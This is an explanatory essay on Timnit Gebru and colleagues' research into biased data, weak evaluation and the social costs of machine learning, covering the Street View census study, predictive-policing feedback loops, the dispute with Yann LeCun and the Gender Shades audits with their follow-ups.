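# Timnit Gebru and colleagues on large-scale data and the social costs of machine learning

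## Who are Timnit Gebru and her colleagues, and what do they argue?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist, born in Ethiopia to Eritrean parents, who studies how artificial intelligence harms people with little say in how companies build it. She works in machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2018, she and various co-authors have argued that developers of machine learning systems collect data carelessly and test the systems badly, and that the resulting harm falls on the people who benefit least. The co-authors do not agree on everything, so it matters who made which claim.

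### From street images to criticism

Gebru worked with large-scale data before she criticised it. Her doctoral research at Stanford, in the laboratory of the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, addressed delays in US demographic data. The United States spends more than $250 million a year on the American Community Survey, a door-to-door study of income, race, education and work, but figures for places with fewer than 65,000 people typically arrive about two and a half years late. In *Using deep learning and Google Street View to estimate the demographic makeup*, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017) asked whether pictures of cars could be used to estimate such figures sooner.

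They collected some 50 million Google Street View images from 200 US cities. Crowd workers and car experts marked and identified the cars in a sample of the images, and a detection program learned from that sample to find cars in the rest. It found 22 million, about 8% of all the vehicles in the country. A neural network then sorted each car into one of 2,657 types by make, model and year. The team used a fairly simple statistical model to link the mix of cars in an area to its survey results and votes. They fitted this model only on counties whose names begin with A, B or C, which held 35 of the cities, and used it to predict the results for the other 165.

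The predictions were good. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, estimates of median household income correlated with the survey at 0.82 and estimates of the share of Black residents at 0.81, but estimates of the share of people without a high-school degree correlated at only 0.54. One finding can be applied without a neural network. A city with more sedans than pickup trucks had an 88% chance of voting Democratic, and one with more pickups had an 82% chance of voting Republican.

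The network named the exact type of car correctly only a third of the time, so the estimates presumably rely on errors averaging out over many vehicles. The method failed to estimate the share of farmers in an area, with a correlation of zero. The results describe neighbourhoods and do not justify guesses about the owner of a particular car.

Gebru and colleagues addressed the ethics of the method in one sentence, which warned against using public data to compromise citizens' reasonable expectations of privacy. A companion paper, *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (2017), used the same images to predict crime rates and pollution as well as income. Two years later, in *Race and Gender*, Gebru (2019) argued that the crimes people report to the police differ widely from the crimes people commit. By that argument, predictions from street scenes could match recorded crime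 rates and still misjudge how much crime occurs.

Gebru worked as an audio hardware engineer at Apple between her degrees. After her doctorate she took a research post at Microsoft, and in 2018 Google offered her a job, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025). She also co-founded Black in AI, a group that promotes Black employment and leadership in the field. She left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper, and a year later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Fortune (2022) described DAIR's research as starting from the places and people most likely to experience AI's harms.

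### The terms a reader needs

The street-image study illustrates much of the relevant vocabulary. Its labelled photographs were training data, the examples a model learns from. The counties from D to Z were a test set, data that researchers keep out of training so that the model cannot score well by memorising the answers.

A benchmark is a test that many researchers use to compare their systems, and what a good score means depends on who is in it. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection of face images, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience. A system that failed on one in three darker-skinned faces and on nobody else would still get about 95% of Adience right.

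Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so developers of newer systems avoided much of it by taking text and pictures from the web in bulk. A web crawl is an automatic collection of web pages, and the best-known one, Common Crawl, holds billions of pages.

A language model is a system trained to predict text. In training, the model receives a passage without its next word and assigns a probability to every candidate. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. No human has to label anything, because the text already contains that word. To write, the finished model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats. Companies now follow this with post-training, which is further training to make the model follow instructions and avoid unwanted output. Post-training became standard only after Gebru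 and her colleagues had written their best-known paper, which matters when judging how well the paper has aged.

Researchers on fairness distinguish two kinds of harm, and Gebru gives an example of each. Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a hiring tool because it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. An employer who acted on such scores would do allocational harm, which means withholding a good, such as a job or a loan, from a person or group. In her other example, language tools trained on newspapers completed the analogy "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to X" with "homemaker". Although the analogy itself doesn't deprive anyone of a job, it is a representational harm, which a system does when it demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. An auditor can measure allocational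 harm by counting rejected applicants, but has to decide what counts as demeaning before measuring how often a system demeans people.

### The main works

Ten publications carry most of the argument.

- 2018: Buolamwini and Gebru asked in *Gender Shades* whether commercial programs that guess gender from a face work equally well for women and men of different skin types.
- 2018: Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and five colleagues asked in *Datasheets for Datasets* what the makers of a dataset should write down about it.
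- 2019: Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, Gebru among them, asked in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* what developers should publish about a finished model.
- 2019: Gebru, writing alone in *Race and Gender*, asked why AI so often works against groups that already face discrimination.
- 2020: Eun Seo Jo and Gebru asked in *Lessons from Archives* what collectors of training data could learn from archivists.
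- 2020: Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Gebru and four colleagues asked in *Saving Face* what ethical problems arise when researchers audit face-analysis systems.
- 2021: Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), asked what risks come with ever larger language models, and whether a model can be too big.
- 2022: Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Gebru asked in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* who labels and moderates the data, and on what terms.
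- 2023: Harry Jiang and eight colleagues, again including Gebru, asked in *AI Art and Its Impact on Artists* what image generators do to the people whose pictures trained them.
- 2024: Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres asked in *The TESCREAL Bundle* which ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven futurist movements.

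Gebru is the first or only author of just three of the ten works, which is a reason to be careful about calling the whole programme hers. Author lists can also mislead. The 2021 paper appeared under four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", but in her slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited seven people: herself, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

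### The argument in five premises

The following claims form one chain of reasoning, though the works differ in subject and method, and each relies on some of the claims more than others.

1. Data reflect unequal societies. Gebru gives the example of Oakland, California, where a national survey showed drug use spread fairly evenly while reports of it to the police clustered in mostly Black neighbourhoods. A model trained on the reports learns the clustering.
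2. Size does not correct this. A bigger web crawl still leaves out people who have no internet access. In a conversation with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, Gebru added that Wikipedia is mostly about men and about certain parts of the world. She concluded that models trained on such data repeat "hegemonic views", meaning the outlook of a society's dominant groups.
3. Common tests miss the resulting harm. An average can hide a high error rate in a small group, as the arithmetic on Adience shows. A stereotype in an otherwise fluent sentence may never enter an accuracy score at all.
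4. Costs and benefits fall on different people. Drawing on earlier books about automated decisions in the United States, Gebru argued that poorer people face more of these decisions than richer people do, so that companies and agencies use the tools most on those whom the tools treat worst.
5. Therefore builders should plan, document and limit what they build. Bender and colleagues recommended weighing environmental and financial costs first, choosing and documenting data instead of "ingesting everything on the web", and pursuing research that does not depend on ever larger models.

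The first four are factual claims, and evidence could overturn any of them. The last is a recommendation, which doesn't follow from facts alone. It also depends on the judgement that those who cause harm owe something to the people they harm, even when the total benefit is larger. Someone who cares only about the total could accept all four factual claims and keep building without slowing down.

Some of the factual claims are also less secure than others. The claims about size and testing are the most exposed to technical change, because post-training might correct some of the problems that extra data doesn't, and better tests might catch problems that averages hide. The claim about unequal societies is much harder to dispute, but it resolves less of the disagreement. Many developers accept that their data are skewed but disagree about whether the skew survives into the product. The following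 sections examine each premise.

### Gebru in 2026

Gebru still makes the claim about web data. She told Democracy Now! in *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male".

Gebru's criticism has widened from particular products to the way companies steer research. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview in the July 2026 issue of Scientific American, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy". She said researchers neglect basic practices such as documenting their work and keeping training data out of their tests, as her own team did by dividing counties alphabetically. She didn't name any model or laboratory at fault, so support for the charge has to come from elsewhere.

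Gebru wants money for science to come from sources other than corporations and the military. As a model, she pointed to Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for language revitalisation on its own computing cluster. She said she was drawn to computer science by the puzzle of doing a task with as few resources as possible. The street-image study partly reflects that interest, since it used little computing power but still collected 50 million pictures. Her team ran it on four graphics processors and 200 ordinary processor cores, and accepted a slightly less accurate car detector because it finished in two weeks instead of two months.

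On 30 September 2026 Gebru became one of four winners of the Right Livelihood Award, which the Swedish-German philanthropist Jakob von Uexkull created in 1980 for work towards a more just and peaceful world. The Associated Press reported in *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) that the foundation chose the four from 200 nominations. The citation in Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology rooted in justice and lived experience. It recognises her public role and does not assess her individual studies.

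Her first book, *Deep Unlearning*, is due out in the United States on 16 February 2027 (Simon & Schuster's *Deep Unlearning* page) and in Britain on 2 March (Verso's *Deep Unlearning* page). When preorders opened in August, Brittle Paper (2026) quoted her as saying that editors had cut 50,000 words. For now, readers have only the publishers' descriptions and her interviews. Simon & Schuster calls the book "part memoir and part manifesto". According to the publisher, Gebru grew up believing that science and mathematics were reliably objective, but during her years at Stanford, Apple, Microsoft and Google she came to suspect that the injustices she had met elsewhere pervaded technology too.

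## Where does bias in machine learning come from?

*Race and Gender* describes a biased model as the last step of a process that begins long before training. Somebody decides what to measure, an institution acts on the measurements, and the results become the next batch of data. Gebru argued that the people in charge at each step tend to come from a narrow part of society and overlook how their choices affect everyone else.

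### Measuring the wrong thing

Gebru gives an example older than modern machine learning, IBM's use of its Programmer Aptitude Test, which resembled an IQ test, to pick programmers. The historian Nathan Ensmenger, whom she quotes, complained that the test's mathematical trivia, logic puzzles and word games left no room for problems that depend on context. Employers who use such a test select for somebody's idea of a good programmer and reject the people who could have proved that idea wrong. They can check for this, as Google did with its interview brain teasers. Its internal studies found no connection between the brain teasers and how well recruits later did, and the company dropped them.

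That check only works if success in the job is itself a fair measure, which Gebru disputes. A company that is hostile to women will promote fewer of them, and women will then look worse at the work in its records. She applied this argument to Amazon's hiring tool. According to *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020), engineers built the tool from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from white men, and men held 74% of the company's managerial posts. Gebru expected such a tool to reinforce its own bias. It would favour men, the men would do well in a workplace that suits them, and their success would become new evidence for favouring men. Amazon scrapped the tool, so the case shows that a model learned a bias but not that the rest of this cycle took place.

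A model trained on biased decisions doesn't always repeat the bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses a standard economic model of discrimination to describe when the bias can reverse. Suppose a manager dislikes hiring women and takes only those who are outstanding in ways that a résumé doesn't show. The women on the staff will outperform men with similar résumés, so a model trained on their performance will favour female applicants. The more prejudiced the manager, the more the model favours women. But this depends on an accurate record of the women's performance, which a hostile workplace would distort. An auditor therefore has to check separately whom the company hired and how it judged them afterwards.

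### A feedback loop in numbers

Gebru's other example of a loop is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The loop is easiest to explain with invented numbers.

Two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Because of past policing, the record holds 60 incidents for North and 40 for South. The city has 100 patrols a month, and each has a 50% chance of finding an offence in either district. Officers add what they find to the record, and the city uses the record to assign next month's patrols. The table gives the average result under three rules, with North's count first and its share of the record in brackets.

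| Rule | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow each district's share of the record | 60 and 40 (60%) | 90 and 60 (60%) | 120 and 80 (60%) | 150 and 100 (60%) |
| All patrols go to the district with the longer record | 60 and 40 (60%) | 110 and 40 (73%) | 160 and 40 (80%) | 210 and 40 (84%) |
| Patrols follow the record, but the city discounts finds from heavily patrolled districts | 60 and 40 (60%) | 72 and 52 (58%) | 84 and 64 (57%) | 96 and 76 (56%) |

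If the police divide patrols according to each district's share of the count, the gap in raw counts grows from 20 to 50 within three months, but North's share stays the same. The police therefore never learn that the districts are alike. If they send every patrol to North, the apparent hotspot, its share rises towards 100%.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the general case with one officer who chooses between two districts each day at random, weighted by each district's recorded crime. If the districts have equal crime, each one's long-run share of visits is random, with an average equal to its starting share of the record, so it depends on history and luck rather than crime. If the crime rates differ at all, the officer eventually goes to the higher-crime district every day, even at rates of 10% and 11%, where a fair split would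 be nearly even.

This can take a very long time. If both districts start with 50 incidents and no records expire, the busier one reaches a 90% share in the model only after more than a trillion recorded incidents. The loop runs much faster when old records drop out, as they do in PredPol, the best-known commercial system.

A district that gets 60% of the patrols will produce more finds simply because more officers are looking, so the city should discard 60% of the finds from there and 40% from the other district. In the example, this reduces North's 30 finds and South's 20 to 12 each. Equal crime now adds equal numbers to the record, and North's share falls to about 52.5% after a year. Calls from residents also weaken the loop, because they come in whether or not a patrol is nearby, but Ensign and colleagues found that they don't generally remove it.

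They tried the correction on data from Oakland. The region with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and one chosen at random had 7. Estimated drug use in the two was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, which would justify sending 61% of patrols to the first. Without the correction, their simulated police force sent every patrol there, but with it the share settled near 61%. The correction assumes, however, that patrols discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. If officers stop more people per hour in one district than in the other, discounting by the number of patrols leaves that difference in the data.

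The Oakland data came from a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which Gebru relied on. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they ran PredPol's published algorithm on police reports of drug crime from 2010, and it picked out mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This was a simulation, and no Oakland patrol followed its output. PredPol objected, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively.

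PredPol's founders later studied real deployments in Los Angeles. They found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hotspots, The Markup (2021) reported. This counts against the idea that the software made matters worse there, but it is little evidence of whether policing was fair to begin with, since the analysts may have used the same skewed records. The feedback loop is mathematically sound, but the evidence that it did damage in an actual city is weaker than Gebru suggests.

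### Why a perfect sample can still be biased

Collecting better data, as many engineers would, solves only part of the problem because some bias exists before anyone draws a sample. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) described two kinds. Historical bias is real inequality that the data reflect accurately, such as the shortage of women among a country's past presidents. Representational bias is a mismatch between the world and the part of it that is recorded digitally. (It is a fault in a dataset, unlike the representational harm of a demeaning output.) Their example is the United Arab Emirates, where a stigma against women photographing their faces leaves women underrepresented in such pictures. People also destroy records deliberately, as Gestapo officers did when they burned their files at the end of the Second World War.

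Suppose women are half of a country's population but hold 10% of its senior management posts. A complete list of those managers would have no representational bias, but 90% of the names would still belong to men. A model trained on the list to recognise "people like our managers" would learn to prefer men, even though the data was flawless. Collecting more data would not help, because the list is already complete. Someone has to decide whether the model should reproduce the pattern, which cannot be determined from the data.

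### The dispute with Yann LeCun

This disagreement became a public quarrel in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one. It searches the output of a face generator for a realistic face that would match the input if pixelated. It cannot recover the original photograph, because pixelation destroys the detail. On 20 June a Twitter user gave it a small but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man.

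Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the generator had learned mostly from white faces, and that if the same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal, "everyone will look African". Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed him to a tutorial she had just given with Emily Denton and asked him to listen to people from marginalised communities.

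In the exchange, which The Gradient collected, LeCun answered in 17 tweets that he had meant only this system. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and the way people deploy it. He still held that modern networks, which learn their own features from raw input, leave "data as the primary source of bias". He ended by asking for a discussion without emotion or assumptions of bad intent. Gebru wrote that she had better things to do. Several researchers accused him of lecturing an expert on her own subject and policing her tone, while others thought he had argued in good faith. Days later he tweeted that he admired her work, according to VentureBeat, and before the end of the month he announced that he was leaving Twitter.

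LeCun himself listed five causes of bias, so he and Gebru were closer than their quarrel suggests. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, helps clarify their remaining disagreement by distinguishing where a bias sits in a system from who is responsible for it. LeCun was mostly discussing where it sits. He also said that bias was less a concern for researchers than for the engineers who build products, which many of his critics could not accept because engineers take their methods from researchers.

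The evidence on PULSE itself mostly supports LeCun. PULSE's makers also blamed unbalanced training data, and after they retrained it on more diverse faces, its accuracy with respect to race was between 79% and 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) tested PULSE with a generator trained on a balanced set of images, half of them cats. PULSE then appeared to meet all three of the paper's fairness criteria, except when the input was a single pixel.

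Real data sets are rarely balanced, and when they aren't, the choice of algorithm also affects bias. Suppose a blurred image fits 80 white faces and 20 Black faces in the training data. A program that always returns the most likely kind of face will return a white one every time. With the same data, a program that picks at random among the matching faces will return a Black one a fifth of the time.

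### Does the design of a model matter?

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker argued that real data are too messy to repair completely and that designers cannot foresee every feature that will cause trouble. Routine design choices then determine who bears the remaining errors. These include how long to train and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single person's record can influence a model. Differential privacy protects everyone's privacy, but it can reduce accuracy more for a small group because the model has few records of that group to learn from.

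LeCun had written that choosing between standard types of network would not make a system favour certain kinds of people. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) came close to testing this in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*. They trained face-identification systems 355 times, combining 29 architectures with different training settings, on two photo collections they had balanced by gender. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the system placed closer to it than a picture of the same person. They measured unfairness as the difference between the average counts for men and women.

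That difference varied widely from one design to another and had little to do with overall accuracy. Among the reasonably accurate systems, the correlation between error and unfairness was 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other, so choosing the most accurate model does not ensure a fair one. The team then used a program to search for designs that were both accurate and fair, and on the celebrity photos it found some that beat every accurate standard model. They concluded that bias is "inherent" to architectures, which goes too far because equal numbers of men and women do not guarantee equally informative pictures of them. They did establish that design can widen or narrow the gap when the data stay the same.

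*Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) describes a more recent example, a study of grant-recommendation systems built on BERT, an early language model. The systems were still biased against Black applicants after researchers balanced the data and removed explicit markers of identity. Balancing also led to lower-value recommendations for Asian and Hispanic applicants.

In some cases, the data contain no errors to fix. Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area filled online classes in alphabetical order in 2020 and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate and complete. Changing the data would have meant renaming the children, but the boards could have quickly changed the rule.

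### Is bias a matter of power?

Gebru's objection to LeCun was about more than architecture. In her tutorial she said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society. *Race and Gender* contains several versions of this claim, some easier to test than others.

One account of bias is that the same mistake harms some people more than others. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had written "good morning" in Arabic, because Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them" and no officer had checked the original. Gebru argued that a similar mistake between French and English would probably not have led to an arrest, because the police do not watch those speakers in the same way. She also noted that Google Photos labelled white people as whales as often as it labelled Black people as gorillas. Counting errors would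 show no difference between the groups, but only the gorilla label repeats an old racist insult. This account is specific enough to check, and a developer could act on it by weighting errors by their consequences.

Gebru's claim about teams is less well supported. She found it hard to imagine the translation error happening if Palestinians and other Arabic speakers had dominated the field, and she compared it with cars that manufacturers crash-tested on dummies shaped like men. The cars show that products work best for the kind of people their makers test them on, but a team's makeup doesn't determine which dummies it uses. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) cites a growing literature suggesting that homogeneous teams overlook more harms, and *Biased Programmers?* (2020), which reports a field experiment, treats both biased programmers and biased data as likely causes. Neither paper supports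 the idea that hiring alone would solve the problem.

The broadest version, that bias is ultimately an effect of power, draws two complaints. The first is that it gives engineers little to do. During the LeCun dispute, one Reddit user reported hearing "anger and frustration but no clear, pragmatic recommendations". The second is that it is hard to refute. When Amazon helped to pay for research on fairness, Gebru read the grant as part of a strategy to "capture and neutralize" critics. She had grounds, since Amazon was selling face analysis to the police at the time, but the theory would have fitted equally well if the company had paid for nothing. Even writers who share her concerns see a problem with the vocabulary. *Five views on the foundations of data science* calls "bias" perhaps "the most useless word in data science", because it covers everything from harmless statistical patterns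 to racism.

Data do not always serve the powerful. In *Too old, too foreign, too replaceable?*, a study of ageing immigrants at work, a compliance officer said that AI had given an old prejudice a modern-looking excuse. But a marketing analyst in the same study said that in her field "the data does not care about my passport". A theory of power should explain both cases, and the broad claim that data serve the powerful does not.

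Its defenders reply that narrow fixes can make a bad use of the technology work better. Gebru's example is software that guesses gender from a face, which can reveal to strangers that someone is transgender. Greater accuracy would not make it harmless. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, add that a dataset can make a senseless task look respectable. A model that supposedly detected sexual orientation from photographs had learned stereotypical choices of grooming and self-presentation. Cleaner data would have improved its score but not fixed its premise. The fixes themselves can also do harm. Prospect recounts an allegation that Google contractors, looking for darker faces to train on, photographed homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards.

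Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* that "debiasing" a dataset can create the illusion that the problem is solved. They prefer to ask, as the researcher Pratyusha Kalluri does, how a system shifts power. That question also applies to the policing example. The correction by Ensign and colleagues would send Oakland's patrols to where drug use occurs, but it does not address whether the city should use patrols to police drug use.

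Two proposals partly answer the complaint about practical advice. Arriagada-Bruneau proposes that institutions treat bias as a permanent condition and manage it by studying the setting in which a system will operate, making someone formally responsible for the system, and reviewing it repeatedly after launch. Gebru wanted standards bodies to decide which kinds of system may be used for which purposes. Both proposals are more useful to regulators and buyers, who can reject a product, than to engineers whose employer has already told them to build it.

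## What did the Gender Shades audit find, and has the finding held?

Gebru's best-known evidence about testing is *Gender Shades*, an audit of gender-guessing software that she carried out with Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab. It covered software sold in 2017 by IBM, the Chinese service Face++ and Microsoft, whose research division then employed Gebru. None of the three gave benchmark results for the software in their documentation.

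### How the audit worked

Existing collections of faces were little use for the audit because they included too few darker-skinned women. In one of them, IJB-A, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people (22 out of 500). Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and were at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The portraits should have been easy to classify, since most of the sitters face the camera in steady light.

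Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each face by gender and by the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types and which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. A surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because an annotator working from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour varies widely within each category. The annotators based the gender labels on names, titles and appearance, so the labels don't show whether anyone can tell gender from a face alone.

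In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three services. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each tended to do better on faces from their own populations. The table gives the software's error rate for each group, with the number of faces calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Group | Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
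|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 567 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 703 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned | 589 | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned | 681 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

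IBM's service misclassified the gender of more than a third of darker-skinned women but only one lighter-skinned man. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes, depending on which of the three services was tested.

The table has two small flaws, neither of which affects the main result. The paper's definition of error rate describes the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label, but the numbers add up only if the rate is the share of each group that was misclassified. The Face++ figure for lighter-skinned women also looks like a misprint, since the totals imply a figure nearer 9% or 10%.

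The highest error rate in the Gender Shades paper's main results is 34.7%, but some later texts give other figures. Gebru's *Race and Gender* gives 35.5%, which matches nothing in those results. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) quotes 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM as if they applied to the whole benchmark, but both come from the South African portraits alone. The "33%" that sometimes appears probably has the same origin.

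### What an average hides

Reporting errors separately for each group is called disaggregated evaluation. The audit's figures show why developers seldom do it. If darker-skinned women are 5% of a test set, roughly their share of IJB-A, and a system misclassifies 34.7% of them and 1% of everyone else, its overall error is 0.05 × 34.7% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2.7%. Reducing the women's error rate to 1% would lower the overall error by only 1.7 percentage points.

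Splitting the results by gender or skin type alone understates the error for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Adding the separate effects of gender and skin type also gives too low a figure. Compared with lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error was 1.7 points higher for lighter-skinned women and 6.0 points higher for darker-skinned men. Adding both differences to the rate for lighter-skinned men would give 7.7% for darker-skinned women. The same calculation gives about 19% for IBM and 6% for Face++, but both actual rates were almost 35%.

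An evaluation that looks at combinations of traits is called intersectional. The term comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, and Gebru explains the audit's design through Crenshaw's best-known example, a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. According to the appeal ruling, the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the St. Louis plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired 17 more in the next two years and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 the company laid off about a quarter of the plant's 8,561 employees, starting with the newest. Every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

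The trial court told the women that they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women for years, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and suggested joining it to another case against the same employer. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that this reasoning protected Black women only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from either direction or both can hit a person standing in the middle.

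Gebru's retelling simplifies the case. She says General Motors hired white women as secretaries, while the appeal ruling describes women, none of them Black, making car seats in the plant's "cushion room". The appeal judges also did not entirely accept the trial court's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions, they upheld part of the outcome on other grounds and sent part of the case back. The example therefore shows how one trial judge missed a pattern, but it is weaker evidence of what the law was.

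### Was the sample too small?

The audit's 1,270 faces are a small collection by the standards of computer vision, but larger differences take fewer faces to detect. The 95% margin of error for a proportion p in a sample of n is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). IBM's error rate of 34.7% on 271 darker-skinned women therefore has a margin of 5.7 points, or a range of about 29% to 40%. Microsoft's range for the same group is 16% to 26%. IBM's true error rate on lighter-skinned men is very unlikely to be above 1.5%. Chance cannot explain gaps of this size. With only the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A, the margin would have been 20 points.

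The formula assumes a random sample, however, and members of parliament are not one. A more serious problem is that all but about eight of the darker-skinned women sat in African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were consistent and the members ranged widely in skin type. The gap remained there, with Microsoft's service misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as about 11% despite the perfect score, which is still less than half of 23.8%.

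### Skin colour or something else?

The South African comparison addresses the quality of the photographs, but it can't separate the effect of skin colour from the effects of features that often accompany it. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were scarce in the training data.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), a team mostly from IBM, tested the effect of skin colour by changing it in photographs without altering the face. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, they collected 1,204 similar portraits from the same six parliaments and ran them through IBM's updated classifier. It correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. They then used two methods to lighten the skin of 212 darker-skinned women. Lightening corrected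 only five errors with the first method and nine with the second. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and two with the second.

They concluded that skin type alone has a minimal effect. "Minor" might be a better word, because the classifier had initially misread only about 35 of the 212 women, and nine is a quarter of those.

The gap persisted in tests that excluded hair, which had at first seemed a better explanation. The classifier had been right about 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. But when the team trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, accuracy in one test was still only 66% for darker-skinned women, against 81% for lighter-skinned women. A further analysis, using a network the team had trained themselves, suggested that the explanation lay in the lips, eyes and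 cheeks, often with make-up. Common training sets consist largely of photographs of celebrities, so a network may learn to classify faces as female when they resemble film stars wearing make-up.

None of this lowers the error rates in the audit, but it affects how to reduce them. The IBM team had hoped to build a classifier that ignores skin colour, and found that the existing one nearly did already. They recommended training data that vary by profession, culture and income as well as ethnicity.

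More balanced data do not always close the accuracy gap between groups. Krishnan and colleagues trained several standard networks on FairFace, a dataset designed to balance racial groups. Most of the networks were right about 91% of the time overall, but they averaged only 75% on Black women, the lowest figure for any group. The researchers suggested that differences in facial structure might explain the gap.

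### The second audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, before publishing. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face recognition firm.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
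|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5% |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The three companies from the first audit also became more accurate overall, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they did not have to sacrifice accuracy on other groups to improve it for the worst-served one.

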